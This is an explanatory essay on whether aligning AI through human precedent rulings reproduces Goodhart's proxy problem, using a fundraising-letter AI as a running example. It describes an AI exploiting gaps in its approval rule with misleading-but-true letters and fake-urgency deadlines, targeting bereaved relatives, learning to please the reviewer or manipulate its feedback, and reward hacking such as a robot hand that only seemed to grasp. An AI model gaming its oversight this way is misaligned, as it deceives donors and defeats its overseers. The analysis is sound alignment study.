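# Whether generalizing from human precedents recreates the proxy problem

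## How an AI extends human rulings to new cases

AI alignment tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most alignment methods start from a general statement of what people want, such as a list of written principles or a score for the system to increase. Another proposal starts from human judgments about what an AI should do in specific situations, which the AI uses to work out how to act in situations nobody has judged. Supporters hope to avoid the proxy problem with objectives written in advance, which is that a proxy, or measurable stand-in for what people want, tends to fail once a capable system pursues it hard. Critics answer that whatever the AI learns from the judgments is also a proxy.

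A *ruling* is a human verdict on one specific case of AI behavior. The *precedent base* is the collection of past rulings that the AI consults or learns from. The *extension rule* is whatever the AI has learned that lets it use past rulings to reach a verdict on a case humans haven't ruled on. This rule need not be written in words. In a large language model, it may be spread across billions of numerical weights. In a simpler system, it may be a short procedure, such as copying the verdict on the most similar past case.

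### Why collect rulings at all

Anyone who writes an objective in advance has to foresee the situations it will govern and know what they want in each. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified two handicaps in regulating the future this way, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies the point to AI. His example is Constitutional AI, in which the company Anthropic trains a model on written principles. Anthropic's researchers once tried a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model detected harmful answers well, but the researchers saw a large problem in leaving the model to interpret the phrase from its training data, in ways that nobody can easily inspect. Decided cases would give such a phrase some content, since they show what people count as good in particular situations.

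Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, reach a similar view from professional practice. Medicine, business and law all train people on case studies, because general principles leave out how circumstances interact. Cases also make agreement easier, because people only have to agree on the outcome. Two people can agree that an online service should treat a child differently from an adult without agreeing on why. Feng and colleagues offer cases as a complement to written principles.

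The price is that a ruling settles one case. Something has to carry it to the next.

### The ruling cycle

For example, an AI might write fundraising letters for a charity. Its first draft uses the true story of a woman the charity housed, told with her consent. A human reviewer allows it, and the system stores the letter with the verdict. The second draft describes a family that the AI invented, and the reviewer forbids it. The third describes a character based on several clients and labeled as a composite, and the reviewer allows it. The fourth gives a Friday deadline for donations when no such deadline exists, and the reviewer forbids it.

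The precedent base now holds four rulings, and the AI has to write a fifth letter. It compares the draft with the stored cases and extends their verdicts to it. If no stored case is close enough, or if somebody later objects to the result, a human rules again and the new ruling is added to the base for use with later letters. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar step as future work, in which queries without closely related precedents would be added to the repository as new cases.

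Extending the four rulings to new letters is difficult because at least two simple rules fit all of them. One forbids false statements and the other forbids misleading impressions, so they give different verdicts on some letters the reviewer has not seen.

| Letter | Human ruling | Under "no false statements" | Under "no misleading impressions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story, told with consent | Allow | Allow | Allow |
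| Invented story | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Labeled composite | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| False deadline | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| True story of the one client in 400 who recovered fully, with no word about the rest | None yet | Allow | Forbid |
| Thanks to the reader as "the kindest person in the country" | None yet | Forbid | Allow |

Every sentence in the fifth letter is true, but a reader will assume the recovery is typical. The flattery in the sixth letter is almost certainly false but deceives nobody. Any ruling on the fifth letter would eliminate one of the two rules, but many other rules would remain, and these could differ on how unusual a success story may be before it misleads. Neither of the two rules depends on the woman's consent, so both would allow a true story told against its subject's wishes, which the reviewer might well have forbidden.

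The *edge of the rule* is the region where rulings are sparse and rules that fit all of them give different verdicts. Caputo, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that such a region always exists because any two cases are alike in endlessly many respects and different in endlessly many more. Extending a ruling therefore requires knowing which respects matter, and this cannot be determined from the rulings alone. Suppose both of the permitted letters happened to end with a note on their sources and neither of the forbidden ones did. The rule "allow letters with a source note" would then also fit every ruling, and the humans would have no sign that the AI had learned it until a dishonest letter arrived with a note attached. Caputo concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from its cases.

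### Building a precedent base: Case Repositories

Feng and colleagues designed a process for assembling a precedent base and tried it on requests for legal advice. They collected 33 seed cases, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The game has millions of American users, and the owner sells their data and shows them advertisements.

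In August 2023 the group held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mainly practicing lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts were shown the seed cases with five types of AI response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice without specific facts, a detailed answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types were appropriate and which features of the case their choice depended on. For the game company, these features included the states it operates in, whether minors play, and what data the advertisers collect.

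The researchers then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write new cases by changing one feature at a time. In one variant of the game case the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it for themselves, and in a third they collect it and share it with the company. These variants help extend rulings to new cases because if people judge two of them differently, the changed feature must be the reason. A charity could likewise write one version of its composite with the label and one without. In the last stage, members of the public rate the responses to each case on five-point scales for appropriateness and for possible harm to themselves and to others who ask the same question. They can also fix variants that make no sense.

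*Case Repositories* describes a way to gather rulings but does not test a rule for extending them to new cases. Caputo, who wrote most of his essay in spring 2024 and later began working with the group, noted that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. He also pointed out that the variants explore only features the experts already thought important. If the experts overlook a feature, the repository will contain no pair of cases that isolates it.

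### Applying precedents: Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; preprint 2023) presents a working system for extending past rulings to new cases. Given a new case, the system first retrieves the 15 most similar past cases. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with related meanings lie close together. A person or a language model then decides which of the 15 apply as precedents. The new case gets the most common verdict among those precedents. In a tie, the tied verdict with the closest precedent wins. If no precedents are selected, the new case gets the verdict of the closest of the 15.

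The test used two kinds of decision. The first was whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities (r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole), where the correct answer was what the moderators had done. The second was how toxic a social media post is on a scale from 1 to 5, as judged by two groups: people who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted, and people who had been targeted. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform, and ran the same tasks with a GPT-4 model in place of the humans. For comparison, other participants and the same model decided from written guidelines.

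Precedents beat guidelines in four of the five groups. In those groups, people matched the correct answer 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more often with precedents, and the language model did so 20.8 to 32.9 points more often. In r/AmItheAsshole the differences, 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for the model, were too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's lenient moderation leaves less for precedents to clarify. The samples were small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments.

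After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own final verdict, which the precedents did not bind. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not measurably better than verdicts from written guidelines. So reading similar cases did little by itself, and the gain came from the mechanical step of adopting the majority verdict. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, only the free verdicts improved. The number of retrieved cases mattered less, although results became erratic when the system retrieved only one or three.

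These are good results, but only on the narrow question of whether a community's past decisions predict its further decisions better than its published rules do. The tests applied no *optimization pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for the options that score highest. They used ordinary comments and posts from existing datasets, and nobody wrote many versions and submitted the one that the procedure scored highest.

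### Later tests of precedent-guided models

Since those two early systems, researchers have tried precedents on newer models and other tasks. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an image filter built with 16 labeled images for each of 11 content policies. Humans supply only the labels, and the precedents are the model's own explanations of its verdicts. The system keeps an explanation if the verdict matches the label. If it doesn't, the model criticizes and revises its description of the image and tries again. For a new image, the system retrieves the most relevant precedent for the model to consult. With GPT-4o, this method had an F1 score of 0.726, compared with 0.584 for a prompt that listed all the policies. F1 balances false alarms against missed violations and has a maximum of 1.

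Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared long lists of safety rules with short rules plus illustrative cases. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which has a model try out answers and strengthens those that earn a higher reward. On one benchmark of harmful requests, an automated attack that rewords the request succeeded against the LLaMA-3-8B model 44.4 percent of the time before this training and 20.4 percent after. The model's compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous barely changed, from 88.0 to 89.1 percent. Against a second model, the attack's success rate fell much less, from 84.0 to 76.2 percent.

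This training did apply optimization pressure, but to a reward formula that the researchers wrote by hand: minus one for complying with a harmful request, zero for a bare refusal, and one for a refusal with reasons. The cases were illustrations in the prompt, and no human had ruled on them. The experiment supports using cases to teach, but it does not show what happens to a rule learned from rulings when a system maximizes it.

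*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how an AI extends past rulings to new cases. The researchers gave language models a written policy, a refund or claim request, and three past cases, then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of those cases. They used only requests that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no precedents. They tested 65 such requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, with near-copies of each request as precedents. Switching the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points, as one would expect from a system that follows precedent.

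The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, precedents whose facts supported approval led to approval 26.2 points less often than precedents whose facts supported denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside the approvable cases. The effect was about as strong on requests that human annotators would approve as on those they would deny, so it did more than correct mistakes. DeepSeek was not simply treating like cases alike, because it approved 44.1 percent of the requests when shown three approvable cases correctly recorded as approved, against 55.1 percent with no precedents.

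Precedents also had less effect when they were less similar to the new case. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with near-copies of another request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded decisions fell from about 43 points to 9, and the margin of error on the smaller figure extended to zero. The two sets of precedents also differed in their facts and in the rules they relied on, so the difference in similarity alone may not explain the drop. Still, a scheme that uses past rulings to govern new cases needs those rulings to affect more than near-copies.

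The study also tested the effect of errors in the stored rulings. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, the model's verdicts moved about 18 points in the direction of the errors. They moved about 40 points when the reversals were in the cases most likely to be retrieved. Having a model re-decide each precedent before use removed most of this shift, but the check missed the researchers' target on their main measure. As in the Reddit experiment, the requests were fixed, so no applicant could reword a claim until it passed.

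### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Test scores stand in for learning, and a reviewer's approval may stand in for an honest letter. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

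The regressional variant arises from random error alone. The proxy can be written as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the true goal. A high *M* is evidence of both a high *G* and a lucky error, so selecting for *M* selects for both. Suppose the honesty of draft letters and the error in their scores are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then on average half of any score is error. The best-scoring of 10 drafts will score about 2.2, of which about 1.1 is honesty. The best of 10,000 will score about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is honesty. In this simple model, searching more drafts still finds more honest letters, but the scores of the winning letters overstate their honesty by a growing amount. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

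In the extremal variant, selecting on the proxy leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The paper's example is an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Someone who has learned on ordinary days how readings relate to storm damage will underestimate the damage in the worst storms. The same failure can occur when the underlying relationship stays the same, if the proxy is a simplification that fitted well only within the range people had observed. The extremal variant can be worse than the regressional one, because outside that range a higher score may go with a worse result. For an extension rule, the observed range is the set of cases on which humans have ruled. The argument over precedents depends largely on whether optimization takes the AI outside that range.

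The remaining variants are causal Goodhart, where the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where another agent with different aims breaks it.

### The rule as a score and as a filter

How much these effects matter depends on how designers use the extension rule. They can use it as a *score*, where *r*(*x*) is the approval that the rule predicts for a letter *x*. The AI then searches for the letter with the highest *r*(*x*), which puts all of its optimization pressure directly on the rule.

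Or they can use the rule as a *filter* on the pursuit of another goal. Let *D*(*x*) be the donations that letter *x* is likely to bring in. The AI searches for the letter with the highest *D*(*x*) among those for which *r*(*x*) reaches a threshold *c*. It gains nothing by exceeding the threshold, so it has no reason to look for letters with extremely high approval. Instead, maximizing donations puts indirect pressure on the rule.

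The letter about the one client in 400 shows how using a rule as a score differs from using it as a filter. Suppose the AI has learned "no false statements" as a yes-or-no rule. If it uses the rule to score letters, this letter ties with every other truthful one, and the AI has no particular reason to choose it. If it uses the rule to filter letters, this one passes, and the AI will send it if stories of full recovery raise the most money.

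## The argument that the learned rule becomes a fixed objective

Critics of the precedent proposal argue that the extension rule does the same job as an objective written in advance and fails in the same way. Their argument has five premises.

1. Any finite set of rulings fits many different rules.
2. Training settles on one of these rules for reasons that the rulings do not supply.
3. The AI chooses actions by searching, either for a high score under that rule or for a high return among the actions it permits.
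4. The search favors actions that the rule wrongly approves.
5. Those actions lie mostly at the edge of the rule, where humans have given few rulings.

If all five hold, the AI optimizes a fixed proxy until a new ruling arrives. Judging case by case would then change how people produce the proxy but not remove the problem.

### How training picks one rule

Even a large set of precedents fits many different rules. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every fundraising letter, which makes 1,024 kinds of letter, and the reviewer has ruled on 1,000 of them, or about 98 percent. Each of the other 24 kinds could be ruled on either way, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, fit every ruling. Real letters vary in far more than ten ways, and no reviewer will see close to 98 percent of the kinds.

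Most of those 17 million rules are absurd, and training does not pick among them at random. But the usual test of a trained model doesn't separate the good rules from the bad. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on its training distribution. All of these models will pass a test on held-out examples from the same source, even though they may behave differently on examples from elsewhere.

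So something besides the rulings selects the rule. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that one such influence is the language model that training starts from. They studied reward models, which learn from human judgments to score behavior in the humans' place. They trained pairs of reward models on the same human comparisons with the same settings, starting one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

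The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. In another developer's earlier pair, which also shared training data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Llama and Gemma came close together with roughly 100,000 comparisons, but models that started from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both.

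The experiment supports the premise that the starting model influences which rule is learned, but it doesn't show that this influence leads to bad rules. Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a mistake, and one-word answers are very different from decisions about conduct. Training on a great deal of human writing might also give a model a good basis for favoring one rule over another.

### One letter out of 1,000

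The AI's designers decide whether it searches for high scores or returns. But a charity has a reason to want such a search, because the AI could find letters that raise more money than the ones people would have written.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 possible letters, of which the reviewer would call 700 honest and 300 misleading. The extension rule permits all 700 honest letters and forbids all but 10 of the misleading ones, so it is 99 percent accurate. If the AI picked a permitted letter at random, it would send a misleading one about 1.4 percent of the time (10 in 710). But the AI picks the permitted letter that raises the most money. If misleading letters raise more than honest ones, it sends one of the 10.

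This conclusion depends on how strongly error is linked to return. Suppose the donations from honest letters follow a bell curve, and those from wrongly permitted letters follow one of the same width with a higher average. The table gives the chance that the best-earning permitted letter is misleading. The last column repeats the calculation for a rule that wrongly permits only one letter and is therefore 99.9 percent accurate.

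| Average advantage of misleading letters, in standard deviations | Chance of sending one, if the rule wrongly permits 10 | Chance of sending one, if the rule wrongly permits 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |

The search magnifies a modest advantage because it selects only from the top of the range. With an advantage of one standard deviation, a misleading letter is about 12 times as likely as an honest one to have a sum three standard deviations above the honest average. At four standard deviations, it is 33 times as likely. A wider search finds higher sums, so it is more likely to select a misleading letter.

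The premise fails if misleading letters earn no more than honest ones, perhaps because donors recognize them as misleading. It also fails if the rule's errors are unrelated to deception. The direction of the errors matters too, because if all 10 mistakes were cases of forbidding an honest letter, the charity would lose some good letters but mislead nobody.

When the AI uses the rule as a score, its search favors actions whose scores are too high, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The harm depends on how common very large errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares different patterns of error. If extreme errors are very rare, as in the earlier example of scored drafts, harder selection keeps finding more true value. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, harder selection eventually finds only actions that score high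 because of error, and these are on average no better than random ones.

If error and value are independent, selection can't do worse than random choice. Optimization makes things worse only when large errors go together with bad actions, as when the most profitable letters are also the deceptive ones.

Accuracy on a fixed set of cases is therefore a poor guide to how a rule will perform under search. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same in an experiment with story writing. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used each judge to train a writer. Their *gold standard*, the trusted judge that an experiment uses to measure how far a proxy has drifted, was a larger model trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often than judges that answered at once. Yet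 in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold standard gave a higher rating to the writer trained with the judge that answered at once.

When every judge and writer was the same size (4 billion parameters), the writer trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained by the non-reasoning judge reached 961. The study shows that the more accurate judge was often the worse one to optimize against. It doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and a smaller check with another reference judge was inconclusive.

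### The nearest unblocked strategy

If a bad letter is forbidden, the next one may be almost the same. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, explains why, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable of considering more options.

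In the page's notation, the AI in round *i* maximizes a goal *Uᵢ* and chooses an action *Xᵢ* that the humans reject. The humans add a penalty *Pᵢ*, which gives the AI a new goal *Uᵢ₊₁*, and its behavior looks acceptable. Once the AI gains more options, it chooses *Xᵢ₊₁*, which is as similar to *Xᵢ* as the penalty allows.

The fundraising AI could do this with the false deadline that the reviewer forbade. In its next letter, it might write truthfully that a donor's offer to match every gift ends on Friday, but leave out that the donor renews the offer every Monday.

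Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

- **The AI is searching.** It chooses actions by their consequences, or by some other search, so whatever made *X* attractive also makes similar actions attractive.
- **The domain is rich.** Nobody can describe all the relevant neighbors of *X*. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square works in the same way. No one can check every sentence that might create false urgency.
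- **The AI lacks a complete account of what people value in the domain.** Chess has too many good moves to list, but a chess program knows exactly what counts as winning, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches.

A fundraising AI that maximizes donations clearly meets the first two. Supporters of precedents hope to avoid the third by using the rulings to teach the AI what people value, rather than to list forbidden acts. Arbital addresses the similar feeling that an AI shown a few bad ways of doing something ought to generalize and stop producing others. It argues that "low-value" seems a simple idea only because human minds simplify it. "Poisonous" is likewise one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. If human values are that complicated, a set of labeled examples is unlikely to cover every way of going wrong.

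That answer rests on a general claim about human values, and the page has no measurements of what a trained model learns from examples. A commenter on the page agrees that maximizing a goal minus a list of exceptions is hopeless, but thinks sensible developers will build something else. The author suspects that advanced systems will still end up maximizing something over a rich set of options. They disagree about whether the AI will search hard at all, which depends on what developers build.

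### Demski's regress

A designer who accepts the point about patches might stop writing them and have the AI learn values from feedback. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the same problem plausibly recurs in the learning process. Training works by reducing a loss function, a formula for how wrong the system's output is. Designers turn to learning because nobody can write a perfect loss function for good behavior, but learning values also requires a loss function, and nobody can write a perfect one for that either. Demski points out that a system might tamper with its own feedback or manipulate the people who give it. He also cites mathematical results that no learning method is best for every problem.

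In the charity example, the lower level is the extension rule that judges letters. The upper level is the procedure that turns rulings into an extension rule, including the starting model and the measure of similarity between cases. When the reviewer forbids the false deadline, this procedure determines what the AI learns from the ruling. The AI may take the ruling to be about deadlines when the reviewer objected to deception. The ruling then changes the extension rule in the wrong way, and nobody has ruled on the procedure that caused the mistake.

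Adding a supervising level doesn't end the regress. Demski considers a system with two levels of hypotheses, where the upper level generalizes from human feedback on the lower level to predict which lower-level hypotheses are harmful. But humans have no way to correct the upper level, which could just as easily be harmful.

Demski's own proposal is *learning at all levels*. No feedback would count as final, and humans could correct how the system learns as well as what it concludes. Humans can give feedback on only a few levels, so lessons from one level would have to carry over to others. In reply to a reader, Demski conceded that it was quite unclear how such a system should update its beliefs.

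The regress gives a reason to expect some error at every level, but it doesn't show that the error stays the same size from one level to the next. An imperfect learning procedure can still produce a good rule if there are enough rulings to outweigh its bias. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, this is roughly what happened between Llama and Gemma, but not with Qwen.

### Measuring over-optimization

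*Over-optimization* is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better behavior. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops. The researchers couldn't afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

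Next they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured the amount of optimization with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which expresses how far the optimized model's behavior has moved from the original's. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the answers the optimized model gives. For best-of-*n* sampling, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. The fitted curves use its square root, *d*. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives *d* ≈ 1.2, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000, the largest number they tried, gives 3.2.

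If *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves are

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *a* reflects how much optimization helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the best-of-*n* curve rises to a peak of 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. After that it is negative, which means the optimized model is worse than the original. These constants only illustrate the curve's shape. Reaching *d* = 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, and in the experiments the decline could begin much sooner.

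The constants for the two methods are not comparable. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 1.4 when *d* is 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-*n* formula was tested more strictly. The researchers chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

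These curves are also the best evidence that harmful errors occur outside the range of cases the rule was learned from. Independent, normally distributed noise would never make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on answers unlike any it learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

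That is an inference from the shape of the curves, and some errors surely lie elsewhere. In an earlier robotics experiment that the paper mentions, human judges approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Their verdicts were wrong in cases they had looked at. The paper's own experiment could not include mistakes of that kind because it used a reward model as the gold standard.

Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, so they were less prone to over-optimization. Unexpectedly, though, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion.

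### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues froze each reward model before optimizing against it, so no new judgments could correct it. They calculated the effect of periodic retraining but did not test it. If the constants stay the same and the distances *d* add up, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds with a new reward model for each adds *b d* log *k* to the final gold score. Researchers have since run experiments with updated reward models.

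Other later work kept the proxy fixed. Some training methods use human comparisons to adjust the language model directly, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, though a simple quadratic in *d* fits about as well. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't by itself prevent over-optimization. The extension rule can be just as much of a proxy when it exists only in the AI's learned behavior.

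In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of feedback. They showed that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization adds no benefit and risks harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the best achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

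Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold standard with 70 billion parameters, and the results fitted the predicted dependence on *M* well. If the result carries over to rulings, a charity would need vastly more rulings to make a much harder search safe. But the theory assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which cases will come up. A precedent base is meant to collect feedback that responds to events, which Aouad and colleagues leave for later work.

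In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turned the general worry about fixed objectives into a theorem. The theorem applies to a highly capable AI whose fixed objective scores outcomes, including an objective learned from human choices. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an AI acting with no knowledge of the world could reach. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum is a factor that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, multiplied by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome. The factor 1/*p* reflects the need for alternatives when the preferred outcome is out of reach.

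Whether that is too much information to supply depends on the values assumed. Suppose *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and the theorem's measure of how well an AI does with an arbitrary objective is 0.01. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short book, which a precedent base could easily hold. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts by supposing that specifying even one acceptable outcome could take terabytes.

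The paper's basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension sorts outcomes into groups, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups. The precedent proposal relies on generalization that the extension leaves out, such as learning from a false deadline what is wrong with an unrepresentative success story. The theorem also doesn't cover a rule that judges the letters themselves instead of their effects. The paper also proves that some optimization can help even when the objective contains little information, which is consistent with the measured curves rising before they fall.

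### Whether a capable model would generalize as people do

The strongest objection is that a capable model may extend rulings much as people do. People also face rulings that fit many rules, and they still manage to apply past decisions to new cases. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing may have learned much of what people rely on to do this. It might correctly infer that the reviewer objected to deception and not to deadlines. Its remaining errors might then be few, or unrelated to how much money a letter raises.

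Some of the measurements support this. Larger reward models held up better in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In the story-writing study, Raychev and colleagues found that among judges that answered at once, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. Christian and colleagues, however, found that the difference between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, though that question has no right answer on which more capable models could converge.

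Having few errors also protects less than having errors unrelated to return. In the table, where misleading letters have an advantage of three standard deviations, cutting the number of wrongly permitted letters from 10 to 1 lowers the chance of sending one from 98 to 45 percent. Removing the advantage but keeping all 10 letters lowers the chance to 1.4 percent.

With fundraising letters, there is a particular reason to expect the link to persist. A misleading letter makes money because readers don't notice what is wrong with it, and the reviewer, or a model that judges letters as people do, may miss the same problems. If the AI were translating the charity's letters instead, most mistakes would bring in no extra money, and the objection would be much stronger.

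## The reply that new rulings keep correcting the rule

Defenders of precedents can grant that the extension rule contains errors and that an AI seeking donations will find them, but they argue that new rulings keep correcting the rule. When the AI finds a letter that the rule wrongly permits, a human rules against it, and that ruling becomes a precedent that blocks the exploit. The reviewer only has to recognize the exploit, not foresee it as someone writing an objective in advance would.

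Hard optimization may even help correct the rule. Every plausible rule decides most ordinary letters the same way, so rulings on them teach the AI little. A search for the most profitable permitted letter turns up cases on which plausible rules disagree. That search breaks a *frozen rule*, which receives no further rulings while the AI optimizes against it, but it would lead to the rulings that an *updated rule* needs.

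### Two more rounds of fundraising letters

The charity had four rulings as precedents, and both "no false statements" and "no misleading impressions" were consistent with all of them. Suppose the AI has learned "no false statements" and uses it as a filter while it maximizes donations. It sends donors a letter telling the true story of the one client in 400 who recovered fully. The letter raises a lot of money, but a donor who later visits the charity complains, and the reviewer forbids the letter.

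This ruling about a success story eliminates "no false statements" as the rule. If the AI moves to "no misleading impressions," it will also stop sending some letters that nobody has ruled on, such as the one that exploited the old rule by giving a deadline for a matching offer that is renewed every Monday.

In the next round, the AI searches only among letters that mislead nobody. It finds that people give most in the two weeks after a death in the family, so it takes names from death notices and writes to the relatives within days. Each letter is accurate, offers condolences and suggests a gift in memory of the person who died. The reviewer forbids these letters too, because the recipients are in no state to weigh a request for money.

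A critic will see this as another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, and this round supports the critic. None of the earlier rulings concerned grief, so an AI could have extended them just as the reviewer would and still have written to the bereaved. The defender can answer that the new ruling covers more than bereavement, since it plausibly extends to letters timed to follow a cancer diagnosis or a house fire. Whether such corrections become rarer depends on how much each ruling covers.

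### Inferring what several patches have in common

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that the AI look for the general restriction behind a series of patches. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. The programmers add a patch against breaking white vases, but the robot then breaks a blue one, so they add a patch for blue vases, and then one for red. Armstrong would instead give the robot the patches as examples and have it work out what the programmers want to prevent. He points out that even a single patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light.

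Vases are an easy case. Armstrong hopes that an AI could start from a varied set of patches and infer a restriction unlike any of them, such as not imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether people can supply examples deep enough for the AI to deduce most of the restrictions they want. He also asks whether the AI might learn to manipulate the humans instead.

A preference for simple rules won't settle that second question. It helps in the vase example, since "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colors and is also what people want. But "do whatever the reviewer will approve" is simple too, and it fits every ruling in the base, including the mistaken ones. An AI that had learned this rule would look for faults the reviewer doesn't notice, and no ruling by that reviewer could refute the rule.

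Patches can also create new loopholes. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel ships in the rear. Starting in 1982, the organizers slowed this exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. But Eurisko's task was to win under the rules as written, so the episode is stronger evidence against patches than against an AI that tries to infer their purpose.

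### Feedback on how the AI learns

Even an AI that looks for the purpose of a ruling may use a bad method to find it, and Demski's regress begins there. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* presents his remedy, learning at all levels, partly as a way to recover from human error. People who write a loss function mean roughly that good things lie in a certain direction, but a system that optimizes the function treats it as an exact statement of what is good. Learning at all levels would let people correct this mistake wherever it occurred.

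Because no feedback would count as final, the charity's reviewer could mark a ruling as uncertain. If she later turned out to have been too lenient with letters about children, the AI could reinterpret all her rulings on them instead of following each one as recorded. She could also object to a way of thinking before it led to any letter, for instance by telling the AI not to look for moments when readers are vulnerable.

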